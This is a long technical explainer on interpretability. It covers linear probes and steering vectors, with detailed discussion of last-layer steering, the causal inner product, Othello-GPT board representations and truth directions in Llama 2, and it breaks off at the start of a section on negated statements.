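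Steering can change the predicted word by moving an activation across the boundary. Suppose each activation has two numbers and w_yes − w_no = (1, −1). The activation (2, 0.5) has a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". Adding the steering vector (−2, 2) gives (0, 2.5), whose margin is −2.5, so "no" becomes more probable. The vector lowers every margin by 4, so it reverses the ranking whenever "yes" leads by less than 4. Normalisation rescales the margins but keeps their signs, giving a logit difference of 1.03 before steering and −1.41 after. If these were the only two words, steering would lower the probability of "yes" from 74 to 20 per cent.

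With a third word, the same vector can produce the wrong answer. Let w_yes be (1, 0), w_no be (0, 1) and the row for "red" be (−1, 1.2). Before steering, the logits (leaving out normalisation) are 2 for "yes", 0.5 for "no" and −1.4 for "red". After steering, they are 0, 2.5 and 3, so the model answers "red" even though the activation has crossed the boundary between "yes" and "no" as intended.

### Steering with no later layer

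Without normalisation, adding αs at the last layer changes the logits from Wh to

W(h + αs) = Wh + αWs

The second term doesn't depend on h, so it raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the question. This is only approximately true, because normalisation rescales all the logits by the size of the new activation. At a very high steering strength, h hardly matters, and the model gives nearly the same probabilities for every question.

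*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the formula is exact. As the steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, with tokens outside the target concept peaking earlier than those inside it. This happens because a token gains probability only while its own boost (its entry in Ws) exceeds the average boost, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. As the strength grows, probability moves to the tokens with the largest boosts, which raises the average until only those with the very largest boost still gain. The pattern also appeared in tests on real language models, and it resembles a result from LLaVA, where stronger steering towards a type of answer produced a few answers over and over.

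A steering vector added at the last layer can behave differently from one added earlier. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning to train a single vector at one layer, with the rest of the model frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. Most of its effect came from making the answer begin with "To". When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt instead, the base model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

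In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the favoured word was "Step", and the vector's effect was weaker. When the model always chose its most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector acts at every position and so also disturbs later steps, where "Step" doesn't help.

They also measured how steering at each layer of Qwen shifted the activation that reaches the unembedding. The average shifts from all the earlier layers were similar to one another, with cosines of at least 0.75, but the last-layer shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest. A vector at the second-to-last layer raised accuracy more than the last-layer vector did, but much of this extra benefit disappeared when they added the vector after the final layer's computations instead of before. These vectors are trained, unlike a difference of means,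 but no later layer processes either kind of vector when it is added at the last layer.

### Limits of the argument

The guarantee covers the answers a model gives, which are not always correct. LLaVA scored about 91 per cent on yes/no questions. If researchers label its activations by the correct answer instead, about 9 per cent will be on the wrong side of the model's own boundary. A different hyperplane might separate the correct answers better, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that one exists.

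The last layer has to separate possible next words, but not necessarily other concepts. For a model to answer "red" to "What colour is the bus?", its last activation has to favour "red" over "blue". It doesn't have to separate photographs taken by day from those taken at night, even if an earlier layer did.

For earlier layers, the residual stream provides a partial link. The last activation is the activation after layer 29 plus the updates from layers 30 to 32, so the final margin is

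(w_yes − w_no)·h(29) + the contributions of layers 30, 31 and 32

If those three contributions are never large enough to change the sign, the same boundary already works at layer 29. This is plausible, and it makes the clear separation in the LLaVA plot for that layer less surprising. At layer 11, twenty-one more layers have yet to add their updates, so the final boundary barely constrains the activations.

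Separating "yes" from "no" outputs at the last layer is not evidence that training has produced a direction for the concept, because a random model would pass the same test. A more informative test is whether one direction separates many different pairs of words.

### Word pairs and the causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. For any single pair, the logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities is the activation multiplied by the difference between their unembedding rows. This is the yes/no calculation again, and each pair could have its own boundary. By the paper's definition, a concept has a linear representation in the unembedding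 if the differences for all its pairs point the same way. One direction then predicts both "queen" over "king" and "woman" over "man".

The direction that measures a concept can differ from the best direction to add to an activation to change that concept. Suppose the measuring direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for capital letters is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises its scores for both gender and capitals by 1. Adding (1, −1) also raises the gender score by 1 but leaves the capitals score unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch prove more generally that a suitable steering vector raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king", or those for any other concept that can vary independently of gender.

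Replacing the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product turns the measuring direction into the steering vector. Under the causal inner product, concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. The ordinary product has no special status, because stretching and skewing the unembedding and applying the opposite transformation to the activations changes the angles between concept directions but leaves every output probability unchanged. Linearity is more robust than these angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, either all models with the same output probabilities have such linear properties or none do.

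Park, Choe and Veitch estimated the causal inner product from the covariance of the unembedding rows across the vocabulary. Multiplying the measuring direction by the inverse of this covariance matrix gives the steering vector. They tested the theory on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including verb forms, plurals and translations between languages. For 26 of them, the differences within word pairs lined up with a shared direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

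Steering worked largely as the theory predicts. Without steering, the most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". At a steering strength of 0.4, "queen" came first and "king" dropped out of the top five. The results for "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" were less clear. At a strength of 0.2, the top token was "her", which the paper counts as a sign of the female direction. But "her" was already in fourth place without steering, probably as the start of "hereditary". A last-layer vector can only raise a token's score, regardless of which word the token begins.

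Critics have questioned the evidence based on orthogonality. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the reported orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues add that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. This objection applies less to the alignment of word pairs, because that test compared them with random pairs.

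A more practical problem is that probabilities can change even when the odds within each pair stay fixed. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), Park, Nief and colleagues tried to steer Gemma-3-4B from verbs such as "maintain" to forms such as "maintains", using a sentence that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the vector worked at high enough strengths, but at intermediate strengths much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to", much as it went to "red" in the example above.

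Their alternative, dual steering, averages all the unembedding rows, weighting each by its token's current probability. It moves this average along the concept vector, then looks for the activation that would produce the new average. They prove that this activation changes the output probabilities least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all activations with the same score for the concept. In tests on Gemma and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text, it disturbed unrelated outputs less than plain addition did.

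Plain addition worked well when nearly all the probability was already on the counterfactual pairs and the direction was suitable. Yes/no questions meet the first condition but colour questions do not, which may partly explain why the yes-to-no vector in LLaVA was much cleaner than the white-to-black vector.

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite and so no word pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the theory to these and tests it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

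### How training favours a shared direction

The definitions don't explain why the differences for separate word pairs line up. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes this alignment to the softmax function and the usual training method. The paper uses a simplified setting in which each token has a yes-or-no value for every concept, and a context determines some of these values but leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty but leaves the gender open.

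The first result concerns contexts that do not determine a concept, such as gender. Suppose the model has learned the same odds of male to female whatever else the context determines. Then each such context's activation has the same inner product with the vector "queen" minus "king" as with "woman" minus "man". The two difference vectors are therefore equal in every direction that those activations span, though they may differ elsewhere.

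The second result drops the assumption of equal odds and applies to contexts that determine the concept's value. If a context rules out male words, "king" should have a probability of zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the logits of "queen" and "king" further apart. If the activations are fixed, this amounts to training a linear classifier whose weight vector is the difference between the two words' unembedding rows.

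Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, is known to turn such a classifier towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups. That boundary depends only on the contexts, which are the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", so the difference in weights between the two words turns towards the same direction for every such pair. When the activations are also trained, the difference between male and female contexts turns towards that direction too, given suitable starting values.

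In simulations with three to seven concepts, directions for the same concept had average cosines of at least 0.97, whether they came from words, contexts, or one of each. In LLaMA-2-7B, directions from contexts that differed in language aligned better with the matching word directions than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. This is unsurprising, because real tokens do not correspond to complete lists of concepts, and the theorems cover only a simplified part of training. The simulations also give every context its own freely adjustable vector, whereas a transformer has to compute an activation from the text.

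Both theories are about the activation that the unembedding multiplies, so their guarantees apply only to the last layer. Park, Choe and Veitch leave intermediate layers to future work. Even at the last layer, the structure isn't always linear. Lee and colleagues point out that several published counterexamples come from that layer, including a spiral arrangement of numbers in addition problems.

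### Image classifiers

Researchers saw the same pressure on the last layer of image classifiers before they studied it in large language models. Image classifiers also end in a matrix and a softmax, but they choose from a fixed list of classes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio observe that cross-entropy, the standard training loss, directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, while any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

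ResNet-50 is a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. Like a transformer, it consists of blocks that add to what they receive. Probes trained throughout the network had an error rate of 99 per cent on the raw pixels, 94 per cent after the first block and 31 per cent after the last. The error fell after every block except one, where it rose from 76 to 77 per cent. Later blocks have more channels, which gives their probes more inputs, but the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent across six blocks with the same number of channels.

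The improvement comes from rearranging information about the photograph into a form that a linear classifier can use, since no layer can add information that was not in its input. Some of this rearranging requires no training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the layers of a small network with random weights reduced the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent.

The layer where probe accuracy peaks depends on the concept, even within one network. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, trained probes on ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, using 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on the 300 classes peaked at the end, after layer 151, while accuracy on the coarser distinction between animals and objects levelled off around layer 124.

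In a vision transformer, probe accuracy levelled off sooner relative to the network's depth, at around block 18 of 24 for the classes and block 11 for animals and objects. The training loss requires the classes to be separable at the end, but the network can separate them several blocks earlier, after which probe accuracy stays flat. The architecture therefore implies that the classes are separable at the last layer, but not that they are most separable there.

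In an image classifier, animals and objects remain separable through the last layer because the class determines which of the two an image shows, as a spaniel is always an animal. In LLaVA, the nearest equivalent of the class is the next word. "Yes" could answer a question about a dog, a bus or the weather, so having to output it doesn't keep photographs of dogs separable from photographs of buses.

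## Board positions in Othello-GPT

A concept can stay linearly separable through the last layer even if the model no longer uses it there. One example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes recover the positions of the discs almost perfectly from the activations of its last two layers, but changing a disc's colour in those activations does not change the model's predicted moves.

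### The game and the model

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on a board of 64 squares. Two black and two white discs fill the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over. One move can change discs several squares away, and a disc may change colour many times during a game, but a filled square never becomes empty.

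Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations on 20 million Othello games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. Each game record lists only the squares played, in order. The model has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and receives no information about the rules, the colours or the shape of the board.

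On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations encode the board position. For each layer, they trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty from the activation for the latest move. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent at every layer, compared with 27 to 29 per cent on a network with random weights, so training the network had apparently helped them little. Probes with one hidden layer, which can learn non-linear boundaries, had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at layer 7. They concluded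 that the model represents the board in a non-linear way.

A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. Non-linear probes on the random network's activations still had error rates of about 26 per cent, so the trained model must have done much of the computation. But this does not show in what form the model stores the result.

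### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda suspected that the non-linear probes were combining simpler, linear features. His post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron in layer 5 that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. The model predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so it needs to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, but not to identify which player is Black.

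*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) therefore changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a disc of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to over 99 with the same model and the same kind of linear probe. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reported almost identical figures.

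| Layer | Mine/yours/empty, linear: Nanda and colleagues (%) | Mine/yours/empty, linear: Hazineh and colleagues (%) | Black/white/empty, linear: Hazineh and colleagues (%) | Black/white/empty, non-linear: Li and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 75.7 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 75.7 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.7 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 75.6 | 97.6 |
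| 6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 74.9 | 98.3 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 74.9 | 95.4 |

(Nanda and colleagues number their columns from 0 to 7, but the close match with Hazineh and colleagues shows that these are layers 1 to 8.)

In a model with eight layers, the early layers are roughly 1 to 3, the middle layers 4 and 5, and the late layers 6 to 8. Separability rises quickly through the early layers and is nearly flat from layer 5 onwards. Accuracy for "mine" and "yours" is highest at layer 7, but only by 0.2 percentage points at most over layers 6 and 8.

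A linear probe can detect whether a square is empty at a much earlier layer than it can detect a disc's colour. Its accuracy for empty squares was 76.8 per cent on the embeddings and 98.9 per cent after the attention part of layer 1. The model only has to check whether the square appears in the list of moves, which a single round of attention can do. Colours take more layers because they depend on which discs each move turned over.

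### Why no flat boundary separates black from white

Suppose that the activation for one filled square has two relevant coordinates. The horizontal one is +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The vertical one is +1 on odd turns, when Black moves, and −1 on even turns, when White moves (as long as neither player has had to pass). Black's discs are "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns, which gives four points:

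```
                 Black to move (odd turn)
                           +1
                            |
        white  o            |            *  black
                            |
 yours  -1 -----------------+----------------- +1  mine
                            |
        black  *            |            o  white
                            |
                           -1
                 White to move (even turn)
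```

A vertical line separates "mine" from "yours", but no straight line has both black points on one side and both white points on the other. To prove it, write the score of a point (x, y) as w₁x + w₂y + b. The two black points must have positive scores:

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives 2b > 0, so b must be positive. The two white points must have negative scores:

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

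Adding these gives 2b < 0, so b must be negative, which is a contradiction. The pattern is called an exclusive or, because a disc is white when exactly one of the statements "the disc is mine" and "it is Black's turn" is true.

A model could make colour linearly separable by computing this combination and storing it along a third direction. The low accuracy of the black/white probes indicates that Othello-GPT doesn't do this. Nanda also trained separate black/white probes on odd and even turns. Each probe was nearly perfect on the kind of turn it was trained on, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly opposite, as expected from the drawing. He suggests that Li and colleagues' non-linear probes learned to combine the two coordinates.

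An accuracy of 75 per cent is about what a probe would reach if it could tell only whether a square is filled. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right on 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent of squares.

A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept, even when a closely related concept is linearly separable in the model. Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics. If a model stored the squared distance between two objects, which appears in Newton's law of gravity, a researcher looking for distance would call the representation non-linear, even though it is linear in squared distance.

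### What the list of moves gives away

A probe score is easier to interpret next to what a simple classifier can predict without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that classifiers can reach from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers a share of it equal to

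(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score at or below the floor is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the simple description.

For Othello, the description records who played on each square and how long ago, but not which discs were later flipped. Classifiers trained on it correctly identified the state of 80 per cent of squares. The maximum possible is 100 per cent, because the moves fully determine the board.

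| Labels and probe | Floor (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Share of headroom recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 80 | 74 | −30 |
| Black/white/empty, non-linear | 80 | 89 | 45 |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 81 | 99 | 92 |

The linear black/white probe does worse than classifiers that ignore captures. The mine/theirs probe does far better than those classifiers, so the activations must reflect which discs have been flipped.

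These shares depend on the choice of floor. With a cruder description of only the move number and the square's position, the floor falls to 62 per cent, and the linear black/white probe recovers 33 per cent of the headroom instead of scoring below the floor. A description that included a rough estimate of captures would raise the floor and lower the 92 per cent figure. However, Garg trained the probes on far fewer positions than the earlier papers used, so the probes' accuracies are probably underestimates.

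The floor is a property of the input, so it is the same at every layer and cannot change where accuracy peaks. It does make high raw accuracy in the early layers less impressive. Nanda and colleagues' probes reach 90.9 per cent accuracy at layer 1, but against a floor of 81 per cent that is only about 52 per cent of the possible improvement. The share rises to about 91 per cent at layer 4 and 97 per cent at layer 8. These shares are rough because the two papers used different samples of games. The method does not test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Garg also applied it to probes for true and false statements, which the next section covers.

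### Changing the board with a vector

Researchers test whether the model uses its representation of the board by editing its activations and checking whether its predicted moves change to match the edited board. Li and colleagues chose 1,000 positions and, for each, an altered board with one disc changed. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most likely moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves the model included and the legal moves it missed. With unedited activations, the model averaged 2.68 errors per position.

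The edit used gradient descent to adjust the activation for the latest move until the non-linear probe reported the altered board. Applying it at layer 4 and every later layer reduced the average to 0.12 errors. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games could not have contained these positions, so the model must have computed the legal moves from the edited board.

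With the right labels, a much simpler edit worked equally well. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation. This is the same operation as h' = h + αs in LLaVA, but the vector comes from a probe's weights instead of a difference of means. Adding it at each layer reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

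They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a weaker effect than editing the board itself. The probe's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) peaked at 97.1 per cent two layers before the last, then fell to 96.3 per cent by the last layer.

Nanda and colleagues varied which layers they edited and found that the predictions changed reliably only if they edited enough layers together. Li and colleagues had expected this. An edit changes the activation for the latest move, but the activations for earlier moves still reflect the original game, and attention in the next layer can bring that information back. In one of their examples, they changed the colour of the disc on C4 at layer 5, but the probe at layer 6 showed its original colour. The change lasted after they repeated the edit at later layers.

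Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may also repair its computations after an edit, as other researchers have observed in language models. Nanda suggests that the use of dropout in training may be the cause. Dropout randomly sets some of the model's activations to zero, which favours models that keep backup copies of information.

The success of these edits shows that the model uses the board directions, but not at which layer, because the edits covered several layers at once.

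### Readable but unused in the last two layers

Hazineh and colleagues edited the model's activations one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves and ran the model on the two resulting games, which had different boards. At one layer, they replaced the second game's activation with one from which the linear probe decoded the first game's board. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the resulting logits with those from the first game. If the model still used its board representation at that layer, the two sets of logits should have become similar.

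The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers, 7 and 8, they had no visible effect on the predicted move, even though the same kind of probe is 99.5 per cent accurate there.

This is probably because the model has already used the board by then. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises an account that several groups have reached, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to work out legal moves. Nanda estimates that the board is complete by about layer 4 and that layers 5 and 6 use it. The attention heads, which are the separate units in the attention part of a layer, fit this timing. Hazineh and colleagues found that about 87 per cent of the heads in layer 6 follow one player's moves, but only 22 per cent do in layer 7.

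The board state remains readable because it stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, and cancelling it would do little to reduce the training loss.

The unembedding shows how a concept can be perfectly separable at the last layer and still have no effect on the output. Othello-GPT's unembedding has only about 60 rows of 512 numbers each. Sixty rows span at most 60 dimensions, which leaves at least 452 dimensions at right angles to all of them. If v is a vector in those remaining dimensions, then

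W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv = Wh

so adding v changes no logit, whatever the steering strength. (Normalisation may rescale the logits, but it does not change their order.) The board representation needs about two directions per square, or 128 in total, and these would easily fit. Hazineh and colleagues' result at layer 8 is what one would see if the board directions lay mostly in that space. Their result at layer 7 also requires layer 8 to make little use of the board.

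The negative result is limited because it is an average over 50 games and tests only one editing method, which changes the activation just enough to alter the probe's reading. A different vector might have had an effect, since the best direction for steering can differ from the best direction for reading a concept, as the example with gender and capital letters showed. But the same method worked in the middle layers, where the probes were slightly less accurate. Nanda's earlier single-layer edits agree with this. In a handful of examples, reversing the board coordinate after layer 4 usually gave the right moves, and in one example where it failed, an edit after layer 3 worked. The steering strength also mattered a good deal.

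A concept can also be readable in an early layer without the model using it. Hazineh and colleagues trained one-layer models, which predicted legal moves at least about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes read the board from these models about as accurately as from the first layer of the full model, but editing the board representation did not change the predicted moves in the expected way. Four layers with one attention head each were enough for the edits to work.

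The evidence is less consistent for late stages of the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes classified all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the unembedding gave the correct moves. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Hazineh and colleagues also suggest that the model may rely on surface statistics late in the game. But when Nanda and colleagues edited every layer in positions after move 30, the errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The model evidently still uses the board late in the game, but perhaps alongside other methods, in which case editing a single layer would be too weak to reveal this.

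### One model, two sets of rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) later found the same gap between reading and steering for a different concept. In *MetaOthello*, they trained eight-layer models on mixtures of ordinary Othello and variants with other rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move turns over only the two outermost discs in a trapped row. A sequence of moves is often legal under both sets of rules, so the model has to estimate which game the moves come from.

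Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the probability of each game. At layers 1 to 4, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only the list of moves. At layers 5 to 8, they were about 90 per cent accurate. The researchers then added a vector pointing from ordinary Othello to NoMidFlip, one layer at a time. Adding it at layer 5 made the model predict more moves that are legal under NoMidFlip, but adding it at any other layer had little effect. This is unsurprising at layers 1 to 4, where the concept was not yet readable, but at layers 6 to 8 the probes were as accurate as at layer 5.

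Chawla and colleagues traced the cause to a few components. The MLP in layer 4 computes most of the signal about which game is in progress, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it to the components that choose moves. In ambiguous positions, steering these components together in one direction raised the share of probability on moves legal only in ordinary Othello from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering them in the other direction lowered it to 0.01. Steering the second most important head in layer 5 instead did not change the share.

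The best layer for steering changed when the rules differed more. In the DelFlank variant, players remove trapped discs instead of turning them over, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. Steering at layers 2 and 3 achieved about three-quarters of the largest possible improvement early in the game, while steering at layer 5 had almost no effect. After about twelve moves, a random DelFlank game almost never looks like ordinary Othello, so the model can safely treat an ambiguous sequence as ordinary Othello in its early layers. By layer 5, its representation of the DelFlank board has already deteriorated. Steering at layer 2 partly restored it, raising the accuracy of the layer 5 probe for that board from 67 to 77 per cent.

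In both cases, steering worked at the stage where the model was selecting between the games. For NoMidFlip, probe accuracy showed where that stage began but not where it ended.

### Sparse autoencoders, structured codes and larger models

Linear probes can find only the concepts that researchers choose to label. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to represent each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Researchers then look for directions that match a concept. The linear probes again became more accurate with depth, but the autoencoder features for corners and edges stood out at layer 1, and those in layers 2 and 4 were concentrated more on the centre and edges.

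Du and colleagues also looked for stable discs, which the opponent can no longer turn over, such as any disc in a corner. Features that matched stability were most common in layers 2 to 4 and rare in layers 5 to 8. This suggests that stability may peak before the late layers, but the evidence is weaker than for "mine" and "yours" because the number of matching features does not measure linear separability. A linear probe might still find stability at layer 8. The results also varied between training runs of the autoencoder, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may respond to simpler properties, such as a filled corner or edge.

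The board directions also share structure that separate linear probes don't reveal. With three labels for each of 64 squares, the linear probes give 192 directions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that instead learns one vector for each square, one for each label and a rule for combining them. With 58 per cent as many parameters, it matched the linear probes' accuracy of 99 per cent at layer 7. The 192 linear directions can be recovered almost exactly from a full-sized version of this probe. Using the combined representation to change squares at every layer also reduced errors in the predicted moves to nearly zero. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that linear directions may be projections of richer structures. On this view, linear probes correctly find a direction for "E6 is mine"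 but don't reveal what it has in common with the direction for "E7 is mine".

Larger models also learn Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, every model had an error rate below 0.1 per cent. Pretraining on ordinary text often slowed learning. After 200,000 synthetic games, 33 per cent of the pretrained Llama 2's predictions were illegal, compared with 17 per cent for a Llama 2 without pretraining.

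Yuan and Søgaard argue that probes can pick up accidental correlations and do not show how information is arranged across the whole model. They instead looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and found that the aligned activations were very similar. If such a map is exact and reversible, any board property that is linearly separable in one model is also linearly separable in the other. But they compared only the models' last layers and did not edit the board representation, so their results do not show whether separability levels off in the middle of a larger model or whether its late layers still use the board.

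### What carries over to language models

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that tracks a changing situation instead of relying on surface statistics. Its main advantage for studying layers is that the correct board is always known, whereas most concepts in language have no comparable ground truth. Researchers can label every square unambiguously, calculate exactly which moves should follow an edit, and count the errors.

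Othello is also unusually likely to give a clear result. The board contains everything the model needs to predict legal moves, so it makes sense for the model to use a large share of its capacity to represent the board accurately. Nanda estimates that this representation takes up 128 of the model's 512 dimensions. Few concepts in ordinary text are that useful for predicting the next word, and he expects language models to rely on shortcuts in many cases where they could form a full representation. For instance, a chatbot could suggest a plausible chess move by looking up where a piece last moved, without representing the whole board.

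Even within Othello, how accurately probes recover the board depends on the training data. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 140,000 games between human players. Non-linear probes of this model had an error rate of 9.4 per cent at the best layer, compared with 1.7 per cent for the model trained on random games. There were far fewer human games, and predicting an expert's move also takes more than knowing which moves are legal.

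The layer numbers are unlikely to transfer to other models. A model with eight layers has few layers between computing the board and choosing a move, while one with 32 may spread both steps over many layers or repeat them. The argument about unused dimensions is also weaker for a language model, which usually has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions. The rows of its unembedding can span the whole activation space, so a vector added at the last layer will normally change some logits, though perhaps not the relevant ones.

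High probe accuracy at a layer does not guarantee that steering will work there, because a transformer can keep information in the residual stream after its last use. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to any such guarantee, but one small model cannot show how often this happens in larger ones.

The result is compatible with the steering in LLaVA, where adding a vector at the last layer changed "yes" to "no". The concept there was the answer itself, which the unembedding converts directly into token scores. For the same reason, adding a vector that favours the token for E3 over the token for C5 would work at layer 8 of Othello-GPT. The colour of a disc, however, is an intermediate value used to compute the move, so an edit to it has to come before the layers that do that computation.

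## True statements, sentiment and other concepts that peak at different depths

Researchers can label simple factual statements almost as reliably as the squares of an Othello board, since "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false on any reading. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used such statements to study where Llama 2 models separate true from false. Other experiments have followed sentiment, toxicity, geography and other concepts through all the layers of a model, and the depths they report range from the second layer to nearly the last. These depths vary partly because the concepts differ and partly because the experiments measured different things.

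### True and false statements

Each of Marks and Tegmark's main sets of statements follows one template. One set places cities in countries, another translates Spanish words, and two compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Others add "not" to the city and translation statements, or join two city statements with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement for each city, and sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. A statement ending in "China" is therefore no more likely to be true than any other. In the "and" set, each half has a 1/√2 (about 71 per cent) chance of being true, so the whole statement is true half the time.

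The negated statements help distinguish truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", a language model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. A direction that only tracked likely text would tend to rank false negated statements above true ones.

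Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether the model labels a statement true or false. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They copied one activation at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, which is called activation patching, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Patching affected the answer at the name of the city, at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and at the last token of the prompt. The unembedding already converts the activations at the last token into words such as "true", so they hold the answer itself. A representation of whether the statement is true is more likely to be found at the end of the statement.

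Patching at the full stop had an effect up to about layer 15 of the model's 40, just inside the middle third. Marks and Tegmark then made PCA plots of the full-stop activations, without the labelled examples in the prompt. The plots showed no separation between true and false statements in the early layers. Separation emerged quickly in what they call the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for the "and" statements, which require checking two facts. A probe might separate true from false statements in earlier layers than the plots do.

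The plots looked much the same up to the late-middle layers. So truth seems to have stayed visible at the full stop even in layers where patching that position no longer had much effect, presumably because attention had already carried the information to the end of the prompt. In the last two layers of Othello-GPT, the concept was also still readable although editing it was ineffective.

### Statements with "not"

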